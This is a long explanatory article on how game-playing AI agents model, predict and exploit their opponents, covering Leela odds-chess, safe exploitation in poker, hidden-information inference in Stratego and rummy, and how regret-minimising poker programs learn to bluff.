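For games that Leela starts without a knight, Lc0 suggested a difference of 250 points. The user supplies this number, which is the setting's only information about the opponent, so the engine infers nothing. The number implies that the opponent will score badly, but not which mistakes the opponent will make.

Contempt worked less well when Leela started with fewer pieces. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network evaluated some positions as though Leela's missing bishops were still on the board. The developers therefore began to train networks specifically for handicap games, known as odds games.

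### Training Leela against imitations of people

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), by the developer Marcogio9, describes the first such network. The team took an existing Leela network and trained it further on games in which Leela played with contempt and without a knight against an engine that imitates strong human players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, puts the number of games at 100,000 to 500,000 per network. The first human-like opponents included Maia networks.

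Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never switch colours. The network therefore learns to predict handicap play for one colour and human play for the other. Because White was always the stronger player, Leela can give odds as Black only with a special version that swaps the colours before the network evaluates a position.

The search had to change too. Suppose a trap draws against the correct reply but wins against an error that 30% of people make. If a draw counts as 0.5 and a win as 1, the trap is worth 0.65 against people. Ordinary search values it near 0.5 because it gives the correct reply nearly all the weight. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a search that works normally on the opponent's turns for a set number of visits, then freezes the proportion of visits each reply has received and samples later visits from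 those proportions. If the first five visits include four to the correct reply and one to the error, the error keeps receiving about a fifth of all visits, and the trap's value settles near 0.6.

Joshi compared the two searches in games that Leela started without a queen, against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
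| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, Leela eventually gets worse at exploiting a weaker player as it searches more, because it predicts better replies and rates traps lower even when they would work on that player. With search-contempt, more search improves Leela's own moves while the assumed opponent stays weak. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

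An engine that underestimates its opponent takes risks that a strong opponent can punish. Two copies of Leela playing ordinary chess drew most of their games under ordinary search. When Joshi set the limit at five visits, both sides took such risks, so wins and losses together became about as common as draws. Lichess gives an example from odds play, in which Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange. The retreat often pays off against people, but an opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish it.

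### Results against titled players

| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for each human player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 14, 2, 2 |
| A rook | Nine titled players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 9, 5, 3 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 39, 11, 9 |

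Marcogio9 reports the first result, and Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the other two. In Jerusalem, Leela itself played at blitz speed. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) recounts that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight. He also drew a match at an even faster speed with an extra queen.

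People can learn to play against these engines. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for beating Leela over a series of blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. At the slower of the two speeds, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong achieved a winning score, 20–14, after losing overall on the first day. Xiong said that earlier practice against the version without a queen had helped. Leela's network does not learn between games, so it can't adapt to an opponent's practice.

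Several parts of this engine together form a detailed model of a type of opponent, the human-like player. The policy network predicts more human-like moves on the opponent's turns. The value network has learned from games in which human-like players often failed to win from winning positions. The search then treats the opponent as playing at a fixed level.

Leela's evaluation assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, and doesn't model the particular person. In Jerusalem, it therefore often accepted early draws by repetition when the opening went badly. This makes sense against a master but wastes winning chances against a weaker player. As a result, Leela did better relative to its opponents' ratings against the titled players than against the whole field. The network might still detect weak play from the last few positions in its input, since its training opponents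 varied in strength.

### Limiting the risk in poker

Chess programmers mostly judge odds play by results. In small poker games, researchers can calculate exactly how much an exploiting strategy risks, and in larger ones they can test it against opponents it was not designed for. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, ran such tests in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

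Researchers first observed a poker program, typically for five million hands, and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each group of similar situations. They then computed a best response to these frequencies. The results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A80 is a weak program, and PsOpti4 is much stronger.

| Strategy | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Average over eight programs |
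|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | +41 | +36 | +56 |
| Best response to A80 | +1048 | −312 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | +293 | −7 | +46 |

The best response beats A80 by a wide margin but loses to all seven other programs. The restricted response gives up most of the gain against A80 and loses very little against the others. Its average over all eight programs is still slightly lower than that of near-equilibrium play, so it is worth using only if the agent is fairly likely to meet A80 or a similar program.

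To compute a restricted response, the researchers solve a modified game that starts with a weighted coin flip. With probability q, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise, it can play any strategy. Only the opponent sees the result of the flip (*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, 2025). Johanson and colleagues give the example of a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of its hands as before. In rock-paper-scissors, setting q to 0.75 produces the better compromise described above, which plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted response does.

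A restricted response risks a small loss, but Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed methods that allow no loss on average over a whole match. Jeary and Turrini explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) that these methods keep a running total of "gifts", the points the opponent's mistakes have given away. In one version, the agent plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when that strategy's exploitability is no greater than this total.

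Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every choice scores 0 on average against the equilibrium strategy. Without gifts, the agent would never start to exploit the opponent's rock habit. If players could also make a fourth sign that loses to the other three, an opponent who used it against the equilibrium strategy would give the agent a gift of one point each time. The agent could then risk that point by playing paper with certainty for one round.

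*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that checks each strategy before using it. The agent counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation and changes its model of the opponent only where the difference from equilibrium is statistically clear. It then computes restricted responses to this model, calculates the exploitability of each, and rejects any whose exploitability exceeds a limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the gain but cannot raise the average loss above the limit.

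The agent played Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, with its exploitability limited to 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 scripted opponents, it eventually gained 0.209 chips per hand on average. A half-and-half mixture of equilibrium play and a best response to the same opponent model gained slightly more, 0.227, but its worst strategy had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.150 for the new method.

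One test opponent first played with a strong bias and then switched to the best response. Against it, the agent lost only 0.009 chips per hand on average, while a version without the limit lost 1.25. The limit protected the agent even though its model did not represent the opponent's plan. The limit also gives up a good deal of potential winnings, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the 24 opponents and no limit would have gained 1.169 chips per hand.

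### A network that predicts its opponent

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to model and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em. Two output heads share the network's earlier layers. One chooses the agent's action and the other predicts the opponent's. The input includes the visible cards and bets, and 15 running frequencies that track how often this opponent has folded, called and raised in each of five contexts.

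In the first phase of training, the agent mostly played an equilibrium strategy while the second head learned to predict opponents. In the second phase, the researchers trained the first head towards a mixture of two targets:

λ × (equilibrium action probabilities) + (1 − λ) × (best response).

They set λ to 0 for opponents with an exploitability of at least 0.4 and raised it gradually to 0.35 for an equilibrium opponent. In testing, the agent had to judge from its input how far to depart from equilibrium. The table compares its results with those of an equilibrium player dealt the same cards, measured in big blinds (a standard poker stake) per hand.

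| Opponent's tendency | Opponent's exploitability | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too much | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Calls far too much | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Calls somewhat too much | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Plays somewhat too passively | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| None (equilibrium) | 0 | −0.050 |

The average gain over all 12 flawed opponents was 0.106, but only about 0.04 without the one that raises far too much. An agent can predict its opponent well and still not use the prediction well. The agent lost to the player who calls somewhat too much, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffs too often against that player, although a bluff works only if the opponent folds.

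The agent does not use its prediction of the opponent's action when choosing its own, so learning to predict can help only by changing the shared layers. When the researchers gave this training less weight in the second phase, the average gain fell to 0.061 and the loss to equilibrium play grew to 0.283. This suggests that the prediction task helped, but the comparison relied on a single, shorter test. A more direct test would keep the cards and bets fixed, change only the opponent's recorded folding rate, and check whether the agent bluffs less when that rate is low.

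StratFormer receives summaries that its designers chose. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an encoder to turn records of play into lists of numbers, so that games by the same policy against different opponents get similar lists. From these lists, a simple classifier could identify which of 500 policies had played with 57.8% accuracy in Leduc hold'em and 47.9% in the even smaller Kuhn poker, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

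The lists from play also helped predict how much a policy would win. But the researchers tested exploitation with a different kind of list, which a shared network uses to generate each policy. In Leduc hold'em, an agent that received the opponent's list earned 0.260, compared with 0.080 for one trained with random lists and 0.924 for exact best responses. The experiments show that one network can recognise a policy from its play and that another can partly exploit a policy when given the list that generates it, but they don't show one agent doing both.

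### Does exploitation require goals or beliefs?

StratFormer's prediction head explicitly models the opponent's behaviour, and the poker methods use explicit tables of action probabilities. None of the methods needs a separate representation of the opponent's goals or beliefs. In a two-player game against a fixed opponent, the agent's average score depends only on the rules, its own strategy and the opponent's action probabilities. An agent that knows those probabilities in every situation can compute a best response without knowing the reasons behind them. In the tests of how much a policy would win, most of the policies came from randomly initialised networks, which had no learned goals.

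Representing an opponent's goals and beliefs could still help an agent that has seen little of that opponent's play. Li and Huang estimate that confirming some small biases takes about 1,000 observations of a situation, while 800 hands supply only tens of observations. A player who wrongly thinks that everyone bluffs will probably call too much in every betting round. An agent that represented this belief could generalise from a few calls to other rounds, though the label "calls too much" would support much the same prediction.

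Opponents who adapt give an agent a stronger reason to represent beliefs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with a habit of choosing rock and a player using rock as bait can make identical moves at first, but only the second plans to switch to scissors. The timing of that switch may depend on what the player thinks the agent is doing. A behaviour model could learn that people tend to switch after seeing paper ten times. To test whether an agent tracks what its opponent has seen, researchers could hide some of the agent's choices from the opponent. An agent that does this tracking should then expect the switch later than one that only counts how often it has played paper.

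## Do agents infer what their opponents are hiding?

In rummy, players collect runs of cards in one suit and sets of cards of one rank. On each turn, a player takes either the card that the other has just discarded, in full view, or an unknown card from the deck. Suppose an agent gives its opponent a 1/3 chance of holding the 8 of hearts, and the opponent then picks up the 7 of hearts. A player who holds the 8 would do this with probability 0.6, and a player who doesn't with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

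P(8 | picks up 7) = (1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.6

The agent can get the 1/3 by counting the cards it has not seen. The other two numbers, the likelihoods, model the opponent's behaviour. If the opponent would pick up the 7 with probability 0.4 whatever they held, the chance of the 8 would stay at 1/3. The calculation does not include the opponent's beliefs.

An agent may also be unsure what kind of player it faces. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) handles this in poker by separating uncertainty about the cards from uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. If opponents are equally likely to follow either of the two patterns above, the likelihoods average 0.5 and 0.3, and the pick-up raises the chance of the 8 only to about 0.45.

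A trained network could approximate this calculation, or it could rely on counting cards instead. How much it has to learn depends on what its designers supply.

### A separate network for hidden pieces

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces: a Flag, six Bombs and 33 movable pieces of different ranks. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. An opponent's hidden pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas Hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands.

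*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, an agent that learned Stratego by self-play. Once its playing networks were trained, the researchers had them play more games against themselves and trained a separate belief network on those games. From what one player could see in a position, this network learned to predict the types of the other player's hidden pieces. It predicts them one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can learn not to place a second Marshal (the highest-ranking piece, of which each player has only one).

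Ataraxos uses the belief network each time it moves. With 25 legal moves, for example, it samples about 40 possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It tries every move under every arrangement and plays each game forward for 40 moves, with its own move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the value estimates at the end and chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(e^q × ρ^α × π^β)^(1/(α + β)),

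where q is the move's average value, π is its probability under the move network, and ρ is its probability under a policy that picks a random piece and then a random move for it. The constants α and β are 0.002 and 0.02. If two moves have the same π and ρ, a difference of 0.05 in q (on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win) makes the better one about ten times as likely.

Ataraxos won a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, but Ataraxos did not adapt to him.

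Sokota and colleagues also measured how much the learned beliefs contribute to the playing strength of Ataraxos.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Search with uniform beliefs | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Search with learned beliefs | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Search with learned beliefs, β = 0 | 1733 (1701–1761) |

The uniform beliefs would be correct if the opponent arranged and moved the pieces at random, so they reflect the rules but not how good players behave. Learned beliefs add 70 points, which would normally mean scoring about 60% in direct games. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

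The comparison may also miss inferences that the move network makes on its own. That network's inputs include whether a hidden piece has ever moved away from a known Major. When the researchers trained a version with random starting arrangements instead of learned ones, it played much worse. They attribute this partly to the move network learning bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces.

These assumptions come from self-play, so the beliefs are based on how Ataraxos itself would arrange and move its pieces. Players noticed that it puts its Flag in a back corner more often than people do, so its belief network probably overestimates how often a human's Flag is there. However, the researchers trained the belief network with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, to help it handle positions that unfamiliar opponents reach. Any remaining errors evidently did little harm, since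 Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

The last row of the table shows a more serious risk. With β at 0, searching gives much worse results than not searching at all. Nothing holds the search close to the move network's own choices, so it exploits peculiarities of the simulated opponent (a copy of Ataraxos) that other opponents don't share.

### Deductions supplied as input

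DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, DeepNash, has neither a search nor a belief network. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead supplied it with probabilities for the type of each opposing piece. For a hidden piece that has moved, the formula is

P(type t) = hidden pieces of type t / all hidden pieces except Bombs and the Flag,

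because Bombs and the Flag can't move. At the start of a game, any given piece has an 8/40, or 20%, chance of being one of the eight Scouts. If it moves one square, the chance rises to 8/33, or about 24%. If it moves several squares at once, it must be a Scout, since no other piece can do that.

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for any move the rules allow and 0 for any they forbid. Perolat and colleagues call these deductions "policy independent". A hidden piece that chases a powerful Colonel gets the same probabilities as one that steps sideways, although a sensible opponent would rarely chase a Colonel with a weak piece unless bluffing. DeepNash has to learn to extract this kind of evidence from the last 40 moves, which are also in its input.

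Both agents receive rule-based probabilities from their designers, but only Ataraxos has a network trained to predict the hidden pieces. Its search uses those predictions explicitly.

DeepNash's input also contains the same kind of probabilities for its own pieces, based on what an opponent could deduce about them. These could help it model the opponent's beliefs, but the designers calculated them, and they reflect what anyone could deduce from the rules, not what this particular opponent has noticed or concluded. Even crude information about the opponent's view can help. In *InfoChess* (2026), a game about finding the opposing king, simple agents had a learned model of what the opponent could see and used it to hide their own king, which lowered the opponent's score.

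An agent can play Stratego well without a component that tracks hidden pieces. DeepNash has no such component, and it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. Its activations might still encode beliefs about the hidden pieces, but nobody is likely to check, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

### Predicting the winner as an extra task

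Designers can also train the main network on an extra prediction task, which may lead it to keep information about hidden cards. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) tried this in the card game Skyjo with a version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Each Skyjo player has a grid of 12 cards, most of which start face-down, and tries to finish with the lowest total.

SkyNet has two extra outputs, which predict who will win and how the players will rank, but neither predicts cards directly. It also adds information about whose perspective it is evaluating, which Haile calls ego conditioning. Early in training, SkyNet won 36% of 1,000 games against an ordinary version of MuZero, but later it won 75.3%.

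Haile then trained linear probes on activations from 44,179 decisions in 150 games and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Probes on the ordinary version and on SkyNet before ego conditioning had no positive R² for the total of the opponent's face-down cards. After ego conditioning, R² reached 0.168 for that total and 0.076 for the player's own face-down cards.

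This is weak evidence that SkyNet encodes anything about particular hidden cards. The average card in the Skyjo deck is worth about 5 points, so eight face-down cards total about 40 on average and two total about 10. A probe could therefore partly predict the hidden total from the number of face-down cards, which every player can see. SkyNet encodes such a count clearly, with an R² of 0.845. A better test would use only positions with the same number of face-down cards.

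The small number of games is another problem. Probes for the true difference between the players' scores had an R² of −1.062 in the ordinary version and −0.334 in SkyNet. Values this far below zero suggest that the probes partly fitted quirks of the games they were trained on.

Skyjo is also a poor game for studying inference from behaviour. Players don't know the values of their own face-down cards, so those values don't affect their choices and can't be inferred from them. An agent can improve its estimate of the hidden cards only by tracking which cards have already appeared, which requires no model of the opponent.

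Haile tested whether SkyNet uses ego conditioning when it plays. With ego conditioning on, SkyNet won 81.1% of games against the same network with it off. But the experiment removed information about which player was which, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the faint trace of hidden cards.

### An agent trained to win at rummy

A network trained only on reward can learn to track hidden facts. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions when part of the situation was hidden. During training, the networks' hidden states came to carry more information about the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to variables that mattered to the best action, and less about the probabilities it would assign to irrelevant variables.

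In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) looked for similar inference in an agent that plays Indian Rummy, a game with 13-card hands. The agent never saw its opponent's hand and was not trained to predict it. It won 53.9% of games against the strongest hand-written program used for testing, which searches for good combinations and tracks its opponent's draws and discards.

Mohan recorded the agent's activations in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. Mohan tested the probe on games not used to train it and compared it with a simple form of card counting, which gives equal probability to every card not visible elsewhere.

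| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Probe on the agent's activations | 0.744 | 47.2% |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen card in the opponent's hand above a randomly chosen card outside it. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand found among the 13 cards the method ranks highest. The probe finds about 6.1 of the 13 cards, compared with 4.8 for card counting.

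Mohan takes this as a sign that the network has learned to draw information from the opponent's pick-ups and discards. But the agent's input already lists all of these, and Mohan does not report a probe on the raw input, so the result doesn't show that the network has inferred anything from them.

The card-counting method is also weak because it ignores which cards the opponent has picked up. If the opponent has picked up the 7 of hearts and not discarded it, the 7 is certainly in their hand, but card counting gives it the same probability as any other unlocated card. Suppose there are 35 such cards, of which 13 are in the opponent's hand. Ranking them at random finds 13/35, or 37.1%, of the hand on average. If the opponent has picked up and kept three cards, a method that ranks those three first and guesses the rest finds an average of 3 + 10 × 10/32 = 6.1 cards, or 47.1%. These figures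 almost exactly match those in the table, although neither method infers what the opponent is collecting.

The actual number of kept pick-ups varies from game to game, so this doesn't prove that the probe relies on them. Researchers could check by scoring the probe only on cards that the opponent has never picked up in public. If the probe still beat card counting on those cards, and also beat a probe on the raw input, the network would probably be inferring hidden cards from the opponent's play, for example that an opponent who picked up the 7 of hearts also holds the 8.

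Even then, such an ability might not come from reward. Before reinforcement learning, Mohan trained the network to imitate the strongest hand-written program on 10,000 games, and the network could have learned to encode information about the opponent's hand at that stage. Mohan also trained an agent without imitation, and it eventually played about as well. Probing that agent would show whether it also encodes the opponent's hand.

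### Does the agent need the information?

Inferring the opponent's hand may help little in rummy. In Mohan's tests, the hand-written program that tracks its opponent won only 51.0% of games against an otherwise similar program that doesn't.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, used reinforcement learning to train small agents to play gin rummy, a related game in which each player holds ten cards. They tested the agents against a fixed expert program that arranges its own cards as well as possible and ignores what the opponent might hold. The expert won 70–99% of games against every agent. Giving an agent the opponent's actual hand as an extra input did not improve its play.

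Knowing the hidden cards still greatly helps a program that can plan with them. A search that started from the true state of the game beat the expert 85% of the time with 120 simulations per move. The same kind of search never won more than 26% of the time when it had to guess the hidden cards at random. The true state presumably includes the order of the deck, so this gap overstates how much knowing the opponent's hand alone would help.

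A network can therefore have perfect information about its opponent's cards without learning to benefit from it. Researchers would need activation patching to find out whether IRumAI's choices depend on the information the probe decodes. For example, they could compare a game in which the opponent picked up the 7 of hearts with one in which they picked up the 7 of clubs. If the agent infers what the opponent is collecting and uses that to choose discards, patching the relevant activations from the second game into the first should make it more willing to discard the 9 of hearts and less willing to discard the 9 of clubs.

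### A transformer trained on poker records

Predicting what other players do can also reward a network for inferring their cards. Suppose a player has a strong hand with probability 0.6 and raises with probability 0.8 when strong and 0.1 when weak. The chance of a raise is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. More generally,

P(next action | history) = Σ P(next action | hidden cards, history) × P(hidden cards | history),

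summed over all possible hidden cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, use this equation to argue that a network trained to predict poker records should encode probabilities over hidden cards. The argument has a gap, because many different combinations of probabilities give the same 0.52. A network could store that number without separate estimates of the player's hand and habits. It would need the separate estimates only if it also had to predict other things that depend on them, such as the cards at the end of the hand.

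Kamel and colleagues trained a transformer based on GPT-2, an early language model, on more than two million records of six-player Texas Hold'em. Simple programs generated all the hands, and each program had randomly chosen settings for traits such as how often it bluffed. The network learned by predicting missing parts of the records and did not play poker itself.

The researchers then probed its activations:

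- A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy. A small nonlinear network used as a probe reached about 98%.
- A nonlinear probe estimated the player's chance of winning, with a correlation of 0.59 between its estimates and the simulated values. For this test, the researchers hid everybody else's cards.
- Both kinds of probe identified an action missing from the record with about 80% accuracy.

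None of these probes decoded an opponent's cards. A hand's rank depends only on the player's own cards and the shared cards on the table. The chance of winning depends on what the others might hold, but the player's own cards are enough for a rough estimate, since a pair of aces is strong against almost any hand. A correlation of 0.59 also leaves about 65% of the variation unexplained.

Hand rank and the chance of winning were easiest to read in the earliest layers, which suggests that the probes relied on information close to the input. The researchers describe editing the activations as part of their wider approach but report no such experiment. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the network infers hidden cards or, if it does, whether its predictions depend on that inference.

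### Private facts, weighted by behaviour

Ataraxos provides the best evidence that an agent trained by self-play can infer what its opponent is hiding. Its belief network explicitly predicts private facts, its search uses these predictions, and it plays better with them than with uniform beliefs. But the researchers trained the belief network on the correct answers. The evidence that agents learn to make such inferences from reward alone is much weaker, because IRumAI could produce the same probe results by remembering which cards it saw its opponent pick up.

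When a network infers private facts from an opponent's behaviour, its inferences depend on how its training opponents behaved. Suppose an agent trained with rummy players who pick up the 7 of hearts mainly when they hold the 8. After seeing an opponent pick up the 7, it would raise its estimated probability that the opponent holds the 8 from 1/3 to 0.6. If this opponent takes the 7 equally often with any hand, the estimate should stay at 1/3. To adjust, the agent would have to represent this opponent's habits, as the poker model of Southey and colleagues does.

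The opponent's beliefs matter when they change those habits. Suppose the opponent has seen the agent pick up the 5 and 6 of hearts. They might now take the 7 only to keep it from the agent, in which case the agent learns little from the pick-up about whether the opponent holds the 8. An agent could learn this as another rule about behaviour, or it could represent what the opponent has seen and what they would conclude from it. Search programs for poker do part of the second explicitly by tracking which hands are likely given each player's public actions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, a player may even choose an action because of what their partner will infer from it.

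## Does bluffing show that an agent models its opponent's beliefs?

A bluff is a bet made with a weak hand to get an opponent with a better hand to fold. It seems to require thinking about what the opponent thinks. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Perolat and colleagues quote, associated bluffing with asking yourself "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Poker programs bluff very well, and a three-card version of the game is small enough to show exactly what they need to do so.

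### Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays face-down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means betting nothing. If the first player bets, the second can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, and after a call the higher card wins the pot. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets, the first must fold or call.

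In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn, who invented the game, found all of its equilibrium strategies. The second player has only one, while the first player has one for each value of α from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player's opening | First player, after checking and facing a bet | Second player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α | Folds | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 |
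| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability α + 1/3 | Calls with probability 1/3 | Checks |
| King | Bets with probability 3α | Calls | Calls | Bets |

Betting with the jack is a bluff, since no worse hand exists. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player is equally likely to have received the jack or the king, but bets the king three times as often, so a quarter of these bets are bluffs. Calling costs 1 chip and can win 3 (the two antes and the bet). On average, calling gains ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 chips compared with folding, so the second player does equally well either way.

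The second player's strategy has the same effect on the jack. A first player who checks the jack loses 1 chip. One who bluffs with it loses 2 chips against the king. Against the queen, the bluff wins 1 chip two thirds of the time and loses 2 chips one third of the time, which averages 0. The queen and king are equally likely, so bluffing also loses 1 chip on average.

In equilibrium, the first player loses 1 chip on average with the jack, loses 1/3 with the queen and wins 7/6 with the king. The value of the game to the first player is therefore −1/18 of a chip per hand for any α.

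Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When the bet is half the ante, the first player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fifth of the time. At one and a half times the ante, the first player never bluffs, though the second player still does. At twice the ante, neither player bluffs. The players know and can infer just as much in each of these games, so the amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet, not on how well the players model each other's beliefs.

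### Learning to bluff from regret

Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that every competitive Texas Hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays both sides of the game. At every decision point (a card and the betting so far), it calculates how much better or worse each action would have scored than its current strategy.

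In the version that Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, apply to Kuhn poker, the regret for action a at decision point I is

r(I, a) = w(I) × (average score of always choosing a at I − average score of the current strategy at I).

The weight w(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to I. The program adds up these regrets over all rounds to get a total R(I, a). In the next round, it chooses a with probability

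max(R(I, a), 0) / Σ max(R(I, b), 0),

where the sum covers every available action b. Actions that would have scored better become more likely, and actions with negative totals get probability 0. If no total is positive, the program chooses at random.

Suppose both players start by choosing every action at random, and the first player holds the jack. Opening with a bet wins 1 chip half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average of −0.5. Checking averages −1.25, because the first player sometimes then calls a bet with the jack. The current strategy does each half the time, so it averages −0.875. Betting therefore has a regret of 0.375 and checking −0.375, so in the second round the program always bluffs with the jack.

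All the other decisions change too. By the second round, the second player always calls with the queen or king, and the bluff loses 2 chips.

| Round | Probability of betting the jack | Score for betting | Score for checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
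| 4 | 0% | | | | |

(The table omits the weight, which is 1/3 for the jack in every round and so doesn't affect the probabilities.)

In the fourth round, the program doesn't bluff. Calling with the queen now loses money, so the second player gradually learns to fold it, which makes bluffing profitable again. The strategy keeps swinging back and forth, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

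Neller and Lanctot's program has 12 decision points and, for each action, stores a running total of regret and another of how often it has chosen that action. None of these numbers represents what either player believes. The closest thing to a belief is the weight w. When the program updates the queen's response to a bet, it weights hands in which the opponent holds the jack by how often the jack bets, which has the same effect as giving a bluff its correct probability. But the program uses these weights only in training, and the weight for the jack's own opening decision is only the chance of being dealt the jack. The program learned to bluff because bluffing had scored well against the way the other side was playing.

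A single bluff is not even evidence of skill. In the first round, when the program still plays at random, it bluffs with the jack half the time, more often than in any equilibrium.

### Programs that track what an observer would believe

Ordinary poker has too many decision points for a program to treat each one separately, so strong programs also search during play. This search is the best reason to think that they model beliefs.

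In chess, a program can judge a move by the position it leads to. In Kuhn poker, betting and checking with the jack earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent, so a program that searched only the jack's options might bluff every time. The opponent could then profit by calling with every queen. To choose well with one hand, a program must also account for how it would play the other hands it could have been dealt.

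Poker programs do this with ranges. A player's range is the probability of each hand the player could hold, given the public play and the player's strategy. If α is 1/3, the first player's range after a bet is 1/4 jack and 3/4 king. A public belief state consists of the public events and all the players' ranges.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a two-player game in which each player receives one card from a 52-card deck. In a modified version, only a referee can see the players' cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of each player's 52 possible cards, so they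 agree on all 104 probabilities. The two versions are strategically identical as long as the players in the original game know each other's strategies.

Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL learns by self-play and searches during both training and play. Its value network takes the public belief state as input. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, with a standard deviation of 0.069.

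Earlier programs used ranges too. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that keeps only its own range and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand from one decision to the next. When its search stops partway through a hand, it estimates the value of the situation from both players' ranges. Libratus, which beat four top professionals, also took ranges from a computed strategy in at least part of its search, according to Brown and colleagues.

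### Whose beliefs are these?

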